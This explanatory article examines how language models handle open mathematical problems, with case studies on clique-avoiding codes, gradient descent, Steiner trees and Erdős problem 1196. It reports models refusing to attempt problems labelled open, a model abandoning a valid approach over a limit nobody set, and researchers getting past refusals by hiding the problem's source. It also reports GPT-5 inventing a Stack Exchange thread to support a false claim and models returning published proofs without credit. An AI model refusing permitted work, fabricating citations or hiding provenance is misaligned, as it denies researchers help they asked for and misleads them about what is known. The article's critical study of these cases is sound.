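# Using language models on open mathematical problems: original proofs, memorised answers and unreliable claims

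## What a language model does when asked to solve an open problem

An open problem is a question with no known published answer. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists now regularly ask large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for ideas or full proofs for such problems. The model may return a new proof, a published proof without its citation, or a wrong proof, and it is hard to tell which from the writing. Liu (2026) warns in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that these systems write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, and that the difference is hard to see outside one's own area. Which kind of answer a researcher gets depends partly on what the request contains, because of how the model generates text.

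### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, units of text about the size of a word or a piece of one ("unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able"). Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes the probability p(x | x₁, …, xₜ) that each token x in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end.

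The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers set during training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, which for mathematics includes journal articles, preprints, textbooks and forum threads. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. (Technically, it lowers the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.) The model learns grammar, notation and standard patterns of proof this way, along with many particular theorems and arguments, some of them nearly word for word.

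A language model's parameters don't reliably record the sources of what it learned. The same parameters store what it learned from all its training text, so it can later write out a paper's argument without citing the paper. The model predicts any citation it does give in the same way as the rest of the answer, so the citation may be right or invented.

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing entered its training data. The model cannot have learned a proof in training if the proof was first published after the cutoff, but the proof can still reach its answer by other routes.

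A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained further to write a long stretch of working before it answers. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer. In the working, the model may try small cases, reach a contradiction and go back. It still produces one token at a time, but later tokens can depend on intermediate results it has already written.

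An *agent* is a model with software around it. Liu defines it as "model + harness", where the harness is everything that is not the model. When the model writes a structured request, such as a literature search for "quasi-complete local ring", the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Harnesses can also run code, keep notes and start further copies of the model. In Rethlas, an open-source agent that Liu describes, one copy writes a proof and another referees it. The referee receives the draft and its references but not the first copy's working, and the process repeats until the referee reports no critical errors and no gaps. Rethlas also switches literature search off in every other round, to balance reading against independent work.

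### Where an answer can come from

The *prompt* is everything the user gives the model: the question, the instructions, any attached papers and the follow-up messages. The *provenance* of a proof is where its ideas came from. They can come from the prompt, the training data, a search, or a combination of known steps that nobody had put together before. One proof can draw on all of these sources, and the finished text rarely shows which ideas came from which source.

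Training data is the hardest source of an answer to rule out. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia, an agent run by a team at Google DeepMind, found a simple counterexample that settled problem 397, one of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem later turned out to be a variant of a question on the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team found no sign in the agent's logs that it had taken the answer directly from the earlier solution, but they could not exclude that the solution, or something derived from it, had been in the training text. They call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces work absorbed in training without attributing it.

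When a model finds an answer by searching, the source is easier to trace. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten supposedly open Erdős problems, and anyone could look up the papers. But a search can also turn up a result that does not fit the proof. Liu describes a question about algebraic groups for which Rethlas produced a proof in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted monograph. Rethlas requires its agent to quote every cited result in full, and the agent avoided copying from the book by citing a freely available survey instead. The survey's version of the theorem left out the assertion that the proof needed.

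How much the prompt contributes varies widely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on AI and mathematics, contrasts two cases from autumn 2026. Almost all of the several hundred results that OpenAI released on October 6 came from a simple prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, came from repeated attempts by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with the company's model Claude, and Alpöge's own expertise played a large part. Liu's notes describe a smaller example. Two mathematicians, Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch, used an agent called Pharos on a geometric construction, and its first attempt brought no improvement. They then gave it an earlier paper by Bosch and a new lower bound. After about an hour it had a proof that improved Bosch's bound from superexponential to exponential. Bosch next suggested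 that this problem and another might fit a common framework, and within the hour Pharos wrote one up, including the definition that made it work.

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a case of combining known steps, in which Google's model got past an obstacle in computational geometry by using the Kirszbraun extension theorem. The theorem concerns extending a map to a larger space without stretching distances any further. It comes from a distant part of mathematics, and using it here required recognising that it applied.

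### Retrieval, rediscovery and novel proof

*Retrieval* is giving an answer that already exists, recalled from training data or found by searching. *Rediscovery* is reaching a known result by reasoning that shows no sign of using the earlier source. A *novel proof* is a correct proof of the intended statement that experts cannot find in earlier work.

The last two definitions depend on what people have failed to find, so a later search can change an answer's label. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification of Aletheia's answers an upper bound on novelty. For instance, the answer to Erdős problem 1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled the problem.

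The labels also have no sharp lines between them. Feng and colleagues count Aletheia's solution of problem 652 as new, although it follows at once from published results. Kevin Barreto, a member of the same team, had also worked on GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 401, 728 and 729, and he stresses that those arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Aletheia's proof for problem 1051 also uses a classical idea (pass to the tail of a series, then apply a known criterion), but the team could not point to a human argument that had directly inspired it. The solution to problem 1196 appears more original still. Nature reported in 2026 that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had solved it with ChatGPT using a strategy that surprised specialists.

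Even the largest results reuse a lot of existing mathematics. In November 2026 an Anthropic model proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture that had stood since the 1970s. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof uses a variant of a tool due to Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one, and diagonalization, a technique Fortnow surveyed in 2000, handles the other. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said in a comment reprinted by Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

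Human proofs also build on known results. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed with Richard Taylor in the 1990s, uses the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Kenneth Ribet's level-lowering theorem, as the number theorist Kevin Buzzard recalls in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Nobody holds this against Wiles, who credited both. Objecting that a model "only" recombined known methods is therefore a weak criticism by itself. It matters much more how much of the argument had already been assembled in one source, and whether the new text cites that source.

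### Three questions about a claimed solution

In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether a proof is correct, whether it proves the intended statement, whether it is new, and how it was obtained (its provenance). In their view, strength on one point does not automatically make up for missing evidence on another.

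In an invented example, an amateur's web page of open problems asks whether, for every whole number k, there are k consecutive whole numbers none of which is prime. A model answers yes and gives a proof. It defines N as the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k + 1. Then N + 2 is divisible by 2, N + 3 by 3, and so on up to N + (k + 1), which is divisible by k + 1, so none of these k consecutive numbers is prime. For k = 4, N is 120 and the numbers are 122, 123, 124 and 125. The proof is correct and answers the question, but it is not new. It appears in many textbooks, and the amateur had not seen it.

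Suppose instead that the keeper had meant runs of *exactly* k composite numbers, with a prime immediately before and after. The same proof would still be correct, but it wouldn't answer the keeper's question, because the run from 122 to 125 lies inside a longer one, from 114 to 126.

Checking whether a proof is correct, whether it proves the intended statement and whether it is new takes different kinds of evidence. A referee or a computer can check correctness. Someone who knows what the problem's author had in mind has to judge whether the statement is the intended one. Aletheia often misread problems by taking a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense, for example by confusing two operations that are both called "convolution". Checking novelty requires a literature search, and Feng and colleagues found that their experts had more difficulty deciding whether a solution was already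 in print than checking the mathematics.

Even when a problem is labelled "open", someone still has to search the literature for a solution. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems. It listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Erdős had posed the problems across many scattered sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that were already solved. Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that the label means roughly that at least one professional looked online for a solution and did not find it.

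*Contamination* is the presence of a test question or its answer in a model's training data. The test then measures memory rather than reasoning. Open problems can protect against this because, as Liu puts it, the research frontier is by definition not in the training data, but only if the problems really are open.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. A person or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, usually building on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. Because the kernel could contain a bug, Breitner (2026),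 in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running the same proof through several checkers written by different people. This process settles whether the proof is correct for the *formal statement*, the theorem as written in Lean. Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), stresses that somebody must still compare that statement with the theorem people have in mind. A mismatch between the two is one of several ways a checked proof can mislead. The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is new. For example, an Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, but the proof followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument.

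### P versus NP

P versus NP is one of the most famous open problems that people put to language models. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. "Quick" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly.

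The standard example is satisfiability. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

and ask whether some choice of true and false for A, B and C makes the whole formula true. If someone proposes A true, B false and C true, a glance at each bracket confirms that it works. Finding such an assignment is another matter. Three letters allow only eight combinations, but 300 letters allow 2³⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods than trying them all exist, and they do well on many formulas, yet nobody has a method known to be quick on every formula. Satisfiability is also *NP-complete*, which means that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

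Most researchers believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Proving this means showing that every possible algorithm fails, including those nobody has thought of. Searching for proofs is a similar problem, because a formal proof of limited length is quick to check, but nobody knows a generally quick way to find one.

### AI mathematics in December 2026

Models went from solving competition problems to solving major research problems within about a year. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates the turn in research to mid-May 2026, the month an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. By October, the formalization experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were calling AI "remarkably good at proving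 theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, as 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. Mistakes still happen, and OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error. P versus NP remains open, and the day after the two VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he thought it was far out of reach for both people and machines. But the wrong proofs that chat models wrote between 2023 and 2025 are poor evidence about what current models can prove.

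## A published proof returned as new: the clique-avoiding codes case

In 2025 GPT-5 gave two theoretical computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, a correct proof for a question that had interested them for years. They soon learned that the combinatorialist Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. They describe the case in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies that OpenAI and outside scientists released in November 2025. The proof is only a few lines long, so we can closely examine whether the model reproduced it from its training data or derived it.

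### The problem

Gopalan and Sergey Yekhanin had come up with the question around 2015, while thinking about codes that recover as much lost data as possible. They never published the question.

A graph consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A graph with n vertices has n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, so a string of that many zeros and ones can describe it, with a 1 for each edge that is present. A *clique* on a set S of at least two vertices is the graph whose edges are all the pairs of vertices in S.

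A binary linear code is the set of all strings that pass some list of parity checks. Each check covers certain positions, and a string passes if it has an even number of 1s there. Ordinary codes exclude every nonzero string with only a few 1s. Guruswami and Gopalan asked for the smallest number of checks, r(n), that excludes every clique.

Since the positions are edges, each check is a graph too. A clique on S fails a check when the check's graph has an odd number of edges inside S. So r(n) is the smallest number of graphs such that, for every set of two or more vertices, at least one of the graphs has an odd number of edges inside that set.

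With three vertices, one check made of all three edges is enough, because a pair of vertices contains one edge and the full set contains three, both odd numbers. Four vertices need two checks. Each pair of vertices is a clique with one edge, so a single check would have to include all six edges. But the clique on all four vertices contains all six, an even number, so it would pass. A second check consisting of one edge, say the edge between vertices 3 and 4, catches this clique because the clique contains that edge exactly once. So r(3) = 1 and r(4) = 2.

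For larger n, choosing the checks at random gives an upper bound. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each edge belongs to each check. Each clique then passes a given check with probability 1/2, and passes all r checks with probability 1/2ʳ. There are 2ⁿ − n − 1 cliques, so with n checks the expected number that pass them all is less than 1. Some choice of n checks therefore rejects every clique, so r(n) ≤ n. GPT-5 found this argument right away, apart from a small additive constant.

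### Wrong arguments, then a correct one

Guruswami and Gopalan asked GPT-5 the question without having thought much about it themselves. GPT-5 answered that the random bound was essentially the best possible and gave a series of faulty arguments for this. One was an appeal to authority, in which GPT-5 wrote, falsely, both that one of the two had already asked the question on the theoretical computer science site of Stack Exchange and that the answer there was n.

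Another wrong argument contained the start of the right one. Each vertex i gets a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if i is in S and 0 otherwise. The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 exactly when both vertices are in S, so summing xᵢxⱼ over a check's edges counts those inside S. Only the parity of this count matters, so the sum can be done over the field with two elements, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each check becomes a quadratic form Q(x), and the clique on S passes the check when Q(x) = 0.

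GPT-5 listed the values of the r forms as (Q₁(x), …, Qᵣ(x)), called the syndrome of x, and claimed that different sets always have different syndromes. If so, the 2ⁿ sets would need 2ⁿ different syndromes. Only 2ʳ are possible, so r would be at least n. The reasoning resembles a standard argument for linear codes, where two strings with the same syndrome differ by a string that passes every check, but quadratic forms don't have this property. The claim fails for the empty set and the n single-vertex sets, which all have syndrome zero because they contain no edges.

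When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged this step, GPT-5 gave a correct proof that r(n) ≥ ⌊n/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about polynomial equations over finite fields. Over the field with two elements, the theorem implies that a system of polynomial equations P₁ = 0, …, Pₘ = 0 in n variables has an even number of solutions if the degrees of the polynomials add up to less than n.

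This follows from summing the product (1 + P₁)(1 + P₂)…(1 + Pₘ) over all 2ⁿ inputs. The product equals 1 at every solution of the system and 0 everywhere else, so the sum gives the parity of the number of solutions. The product has degree less than n, so each term in it lacks at least one variable. Switching a missing variable between 0 and 1 leaves the term unchanged, so the term's values cancel in pairs and the whole sum is 0.

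The r checks give r equations of degree 2. Setting every variable to 0 solves them all, and the theorem gives a second solution if 2r < n. That solution might be a single vertex, which isn't a clique, so the proof adds one more equation, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 0, which forces S to have an even number of vertices. The degrees now add up to 2r + 1, so if 2r + 1 < n, there is a nonempty set of even size, hence of at least two vertices, whose clique passes every check. A clique-avoiding code must therefore have 2r + 1 ≥ n, and since r is a whole number, r ≥ ⌊n/2⌋.

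The case n = 4 agrees with the theorem. With one check, the total degree is 3, which is less than 4, so some set of even size must pass the check. If the check lacks an edge, that edge's two vertices form such a set. If the check has every edge, all four vertices do.

On other attempts at the same question, GPT-5 set up the quadratic equations correctly but derived only weaker bounds from them. Working without GPT-5, Guruswami and Gopalan later found a construction that needs only ⌊n/2⌋ checks. Together with the lower bound, this proves that r(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ for every n.

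### The earlier proof

Alon (2023) had already proved this exact result in *Graph-Codes*. His proof of the lower bound turns graphs into quadratic equations, adds the equation for even size and applies Chevalley–Warning, just as GPT-5's proof did.

Alon's matching construction, which differs from the one Guruswami and Gopalan found, is for odd n and splits all the vertices except the last into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on. The check for a pair contains the edge inside the pair and every edge from the pair to a higher-numbered vertex. If S contains both members of some pair, the check for that pair has an odd number of edges inside S, one joining the pair and two for each higher vertex in S. If S contains no complete pair, the check for the pair containing its second-highest vertex has exactly one edge inside S, which joins that vertex to the highest.

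For n = 5 this gives two checks, one with seven edges and one with three, which together catch all 26 cliques. Removing vertex 5 leaves only the edge between 3 and 4 in the second check, the same edge that repaired the four-vertex case above.

Alon approached the problem from combinatorics, partly because of a conjecture by Timothy Gowers, and wrote of "linear spaces of graphs" that contain no clique. A coding theorist searching for "clique-avoiding codes" could easily miss his work. The link between the two fields has since become easier to find. Alon gave the Takagi Lectures in Tokyo on the subject in 2025, published under the same title as the earlier paper, *Graph-Codes*. *Binary Multiple-Node-Erasure-Correcting Codes over Complete Graphs* (2026), a coding-theory paper, credits him with the ⌊n/2⌋ theorem.

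GPT-5 could have learned the proof in training. OpenAI's model page for GPT-5 lists a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, about twenty months after Alon's preprint. Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source.

The match between the two proofs is weaker evidence for this than it first looks. Chevalley–Warning is a standard way to show that a system of low-degree equations has a nonzero solution, so it is natural to try once the problem is in quadratic form. Anyone who tries it will notice the trouble with single vertices, and the equation for even size is a simple fix, so two people working separately could well write the same few lines.

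The conversation doesn't look like straightforward recall either. Alon's theorem gives the exact value, yet GPT-5 spent several messages defending the value n. It also produced only the lower bound, although Alon's paper has the construction on the same page as the theorem's other half. Still, a model may retain the outline of an argument without the theorem's statement or author, and a user's objection may prompt it to reproduce that outline. Feng and colleagues call this kind of partial memory "subconscious plagiarism", and it is very hard to tell from rediscovery by reading a transcript.

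Alon deserves the credit in either case. If Guruswami and Gopalan had published the lower bound as new, a referee could have checked every line of the proof and found no errors.

### Asking for a proof and asking what is known

After they learned of Alon's paper, Guruswami and Gopalan sent a new query to GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that spends more computation on each answer. They had originally asked for the minimum number of parity checks as a function of n. The new prompt began with "Do you know anything about the following question?" and then described the problem.

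GPT-5 Pro gave the exact value and sketched both halves of the proof, using Alon's pairs and his notation for them. It ended by recommending Theorem 1.6 of Alon's *Graph-Codes*, which is the right theorem. The sketch makes a small mistake by requiring every nonempty set of vertices to fail some check, which a single vertex can't do because it contains no edges.

A model can fully answer a request for a value or a proof without mentioning earlier work, but answering a question about what is known requires mentioning it. Names and titles naturally follow such a question, which also gives a model with search access more reason to search. The change in wording may well explain why Alon's paper turned up the second time.

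But the model also changed, from GPT-5 in the first conversation to GPT-5 Pro in the second. The second conversation started afresh, while the first had filled up with wrong claims that every later message had to build on. By then the two researchers knew what they were looking for, which may have affected how they described the problem; in the new prompt they stated explicitly that the positions in the code correspond to edges of the complete graph. Chance also plays a part, and GPT-5's own attempts at the original question had different results. GPT-5 can also search the web, and the published account doesn't record whether it did so in either conversation. If GPT-5 Pro found the paper by searching, its answer is no evidence that it had memorised the paper.

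To isolate the effect of the wording, a researcher would give both prompts to the same version of the model many times, always in a new conversation and with the same search settings, and count how often Alon's paper came up. Guruswami and Gopalan weren't running an experiment and didn't do this. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles* that the whole collection has the same problem, with too little detail for others to repeat the work and no comparison with what different approaches would have produced. In *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI describes the cases as "curated illustrations" and warns that they are not a systematic sample. The clique case therefore doesn't show how often a model returns published proofs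 without credit, or how often a second query would find the source.

The case shows that even specialists who have known a problem for a decade can miss a published proof. A separate query about the literature takes minutes, so it is worth making one before starting on a problem and another once there is a proof, which supplies better search terms. Here, a search combining "Chevalley–Warning" with cliques and linear codes would have been much more likely to find Alon's paper than a search for the name Guruswami and Gopalan had given the problem.

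An answer to such a query still needs checking. GPT-5 invented the Stack Exchange thread it cited for a false result, and the only way to find that out was to look for the thread. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In another section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke call a model's failure to find a solution a "soft certificate" that the literature probably doesn't contain one. That seems about right, provided the model tried more than one way of stating the problem.

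### A test with a newer paper

In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, ran an experiment that gives better evidence of reasoning. He tested whether GPT-5 could reproduce the main theorem of a paper too recent to be in its training data.

The paper concerns gradient descent, the basic method for minimising a function f. In one variable, each step follows the rule xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η f′(xₖ), where η is the step size. If f is convex (its slope never decreases) and L-smooth (its slope changes at a rate of at most L), then the values f(xₖ) decrease towards the minimum for any step size below 2/L.

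Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, asked when the successive drops, Dₖ = f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₊₁), also never get larger. This matters in practice because, if the drops can grow, progress may almost stop and then pick up again, and someone watching the values may mistake the plateau for the minimum and stop too early.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, proves that the drops never grow if η is at most 1/L, and that they can grow for any η between 1.75/L and 2/L. The counterexample has L = 1 and uses the function that equals t²/2 up to t = 1 and t − 1/2 after that. Starting from −1.8 with η = 1.9, gradient descent goes to 1.62 and then to −0.28. The function's value falls from 1.62 to 1.12 and then to about 0.04, so the second drop is more than twice the first.

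This left the step sizes between 1/L and 1.75/L undecided. The second version of the paper proved that every step size up to 1.75/L is safe. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the step-size condition without adding any assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, it returned a proof that the drops never grow for η up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

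The improvement comes from strengthening one inequality. Write gₖ for the slope f′(xₖ) and Δ for the change in slope gₖ₊₁ − gₖ. In one variable, the original proof comes down to these three facts:

Dₖ ≥ η gₖgₖ₊₁

Dₖ₊₁ ≤ η gₖ₊₁²

−η gₖΔ ≥ Δ²/L

Subtracting the second from the first gives Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ −η gₖ₊₁Δ. Since gₖ₊₁ = gₖ + Δ, the right-hand side equals −η gₖΔ − ηΔ², and by the third fact this is at least (1/L − η)Δ². So the drops can't grow when η ≤ 1/L.

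GPT-5 Pro kept the second and third facts but replaced the first with a sharper one, Dₖ ≥ η gₖgₖ₊₁ + Δ²/(2L), which is a standard property of smooth convex functions. The extra term gives Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η)Δ². The full proof has the same steps in any number of dimensions. Bubeck describes GPT-5 Pro's proof as a more canonical variant of the first version's proof. The second version's proof is quite different and weights several inequalities so that certain terms cancel. Bubeck estimates that some experts could have found the improvement to 1.5/L in hours and that most would have needed a few days.

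Retrieval is unlikely here. The paper appeared about five months after GPT-5's listed cutoff, whereas Alon's appeared well before it. As far as Bubeck and the paper's authors knew, nobody had studied the question before. Bubeck also read the model's working and found no web search that could have led it to the second version. The answer may be the best evidence, because a model that had copied from the second version would presumably have given the optimal 1.75/L and its proof, and GPT-5 Pro gave neither.

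However, GPT-5 Pro had a lot of help from the prompt. The attached paper contained the question, a proof to improve on and the counterexample that ruled out anything above 1.75/L. It also included a remark that this counterexample stops working at 1.75/L or below, which hinted at where the true limit might lie. The request to improve the condition suggested that it could be improved. So the test shows that GPT-5 Pro could strengthen an existing argument, which is a narrower skill than finding a proof from the question alone.

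Bubeck adds that internal OpenAI models, which could think for hours, derived the optimal 1.75/L without the paper. That would be much more impressive, but the optimal proof was already public by then. Bubeck describes the result in one sentence, gives no transcript or training cutoff, and doesn't mention checking whether the models ran any searches.

The main experiment was also a single run on a single paper, though it was the first paper Bubeck tried, so the success wasn't selected from among failures. The claim that the training data contains no trace of the question is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI can search that data, and a similar result might appear in an older paper under another name. Guruswami and Gopalan had also believed that their question was unpublished.

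## What researchers' transcripts show about prompting

Researchers who publish their conversations with a model often credit the result to one prompting choice, such as hiding that the problem was open or posing an easier problem first. Much of the practical advice on prompting comes from these accounts. Readers can check the transcripts to see what the researcher typed and when the decisive idea appeared, and in several cases this suggests a different explanation from the researcher's.

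### Hiding that a problem is open

Models sometimes refuse to work on a problem that they recognise as open. David Woodruff and colleagues report in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* that when they attached the paper that posed a conjecture, Google's Gemini models sometimes identified the statement as a conjecture and declined to attempt it. The researchers then used what they call *context de-identification*, removing the paper and the label "conjecture" and leaving only the definitions and the statement to prove. They found that Gemini usually attempts the problem when it is presented this way.

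A plausible explanation is that text about an open problem rarely continues with a solution, so a model trained to predict text and then to avoid false claims tends to refuse. If the prompt doesn't say the problem is open, the same statement looks like an exercise.

The main example comes from Karthik C. S., a computer scientist at Rutgers University, who wanted to settle a conjecture about Steiner trees. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, and it may use extra junctions. For example, the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 can be connected by two of the sides, with total length 2, or by three lines meeting at the centre, with total length 1.73. In the conjecture, each edge {u, v} of a graph corresponds to a point with a 1 in coordinates u and v and a 0 everywhere else. The conjecture states that, among graphs with m edges, the Steiner tree for these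 points is shortest when the graph is a star, meaning that all its edges share one vertex.

Woodruff wrote a prompt for an internal Google model and attached only the paper containing the conjecture. The model suggested the Kirszbraun extension theorem but dropped the idea because the proof would not be elementary, although nobody had asked for an elementary proof. Karthik gave the same prompt to Gemini Ultra, which repeatedly declined to attempt the problem because it was open. After Karthik removed the paper, Gemini Ultra gave a loose argument and filled in some gaps on request. Karthik then pasted in a summary of the internal model's output, including its reason for abandoning the theorem, and Gemini Ultra completed the proof.

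The finished proof is short. Two edges give points √2 apart if they share a vertex and 2 apart if they don't. In a star, all the points are √2 apart, so pairing the points of any graph with the points of the star never increases a distance. Kirszbraun's theorem extends this pairing to a map of the whole space, junctions included, that still never increases a distance. Applying the map to the shortest network for the graph gives a network for the star that is no longer than the original.

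De-identifying the problem got Gemini Ultra to start work on it, but the theorem that completed the proof came from the conversation with the paper attached. The internal model had also attempted the problem when given the paper, which suggests that refusal depends on the model as well as the prompt.

Another case in the same collection is evidence against hiding the source. Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni attached a 2015 paper on allocating items that arrive in random order, and asked Gemini to improve it "by identifying and solving an open question from it". The paper studies a greedy rule that gives each item to whichever agent gains most from it. It conjectures that copies of the items, each arriving at the end, add no more value on average than the originals would if they were moved to the end. Gemini didn't refuse to work on an open question. It picked this conjecture and refuted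 it in a single response, using an example with three items and two agents. The copies add 122.6/6 on average, and the moved items add 121.8/6.

De-identification also removes the attached paper's title and authors, which a model can use to name the source of a statement or later work that settled it. Without them, a model that has memorised a published proof is more likely to return it uncredited, as may have happened with the clique-avoiding codes. A newcomer also loses the chance to learn from a refusal that the question has a history. Users who hide the source to get an attempt can check for earlier work by restoring the names in a separate query before calling the answer new.

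### The prompt for Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026 Liam Price, the amateur who solved Erdős problem 1196, gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing its history. The problem concerns *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if every member a of a primitive set is at least x, then the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is at most 1, plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved a weaker bound of about 1.4.

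A commenter copied out Price's prompt in the Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by pr337h4m. The prompt opens with "don't search the internet" and describes the task as a test of the model's ability to craft novel and creative proofs. It asks for "a full unconditional proof or disproof", gives the problem, and ends with a reminder that the argument may need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements". The text around the problem doesn't mention that it is open. GPT-5.4 Pro worked for 80 minutes and 17 seconds and returned a proof. The proof has since been checked in Lean, according to Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page on the Erdős site.

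The proof uses a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. From n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ is the von Mangoldt function, which equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. These probabilities add up to 1 because the values Λ(q) over all divisors q of n add up to log n. From 12, for example, the walk goes to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28.

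A walk of this kind that starts at a large enough number visits each large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n). Every number it visits divides all the numbers it visited before, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1, which gives the conjectured bound.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the novelty was in the first step. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* quotes a forum comment in which Tao said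 the link between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes (random walks like this one) had not been described before.

Lichtman, who had also tried to prove the conjecture, told Scientific American that the new method confirmed a sense, held since graduate school, that problems of this kind belong together. The method is less of a break with earlier work than Scientific American's phrase "totally new method" suggests. According to a comment on Bloom's page, Lichtman pointed out that the traditional argument can be read as a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, so that 12 always goes to 4. The new walk is random and takes account of all the prime factors. Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, announced a paper in which eight people, including Price and Lichtman, write that the method seems to have been overlooked in the literature since Erdős's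 work of 1935.

The ban on searching may have helped by keeping the model away from the standard approach and from pages listing the problem as open. It also removes one way a published solution could have got into the answer. But a solution could still have come from the training data, and telling a model not to search is less reliable than switching the search tool off. The prompt also included a request for novelty and left the direction open, so we can't tell from the transcript which of these mattered, if any did.

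Ten further runs make luck an unlikely explanation. Arb Research, a research consultancy, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro ten times and asked it not to search. The model claimed a proof in eight runs, after 37 to 68 minutes. Almost all ten runs used a random chain of divisors, though none highlighted the von Mangoldt function. But Arb did no comparison runs with searching allowed, so the results don't show that the request helped. Tao suggested to Scientific American that the problem may have been easier than expected and that experts had "some kind of mental block". If that is right, many prompts might have worked. Price's prompting didn't make every problem easy. By Price's account, problem 851 took more than 20 follow-up messages and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time.

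### Choosing between a proof and a disproof

A model asked to prove a false statement can put all its effort into arguments that cannot work. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives the most detailed account of overcoming this problem.

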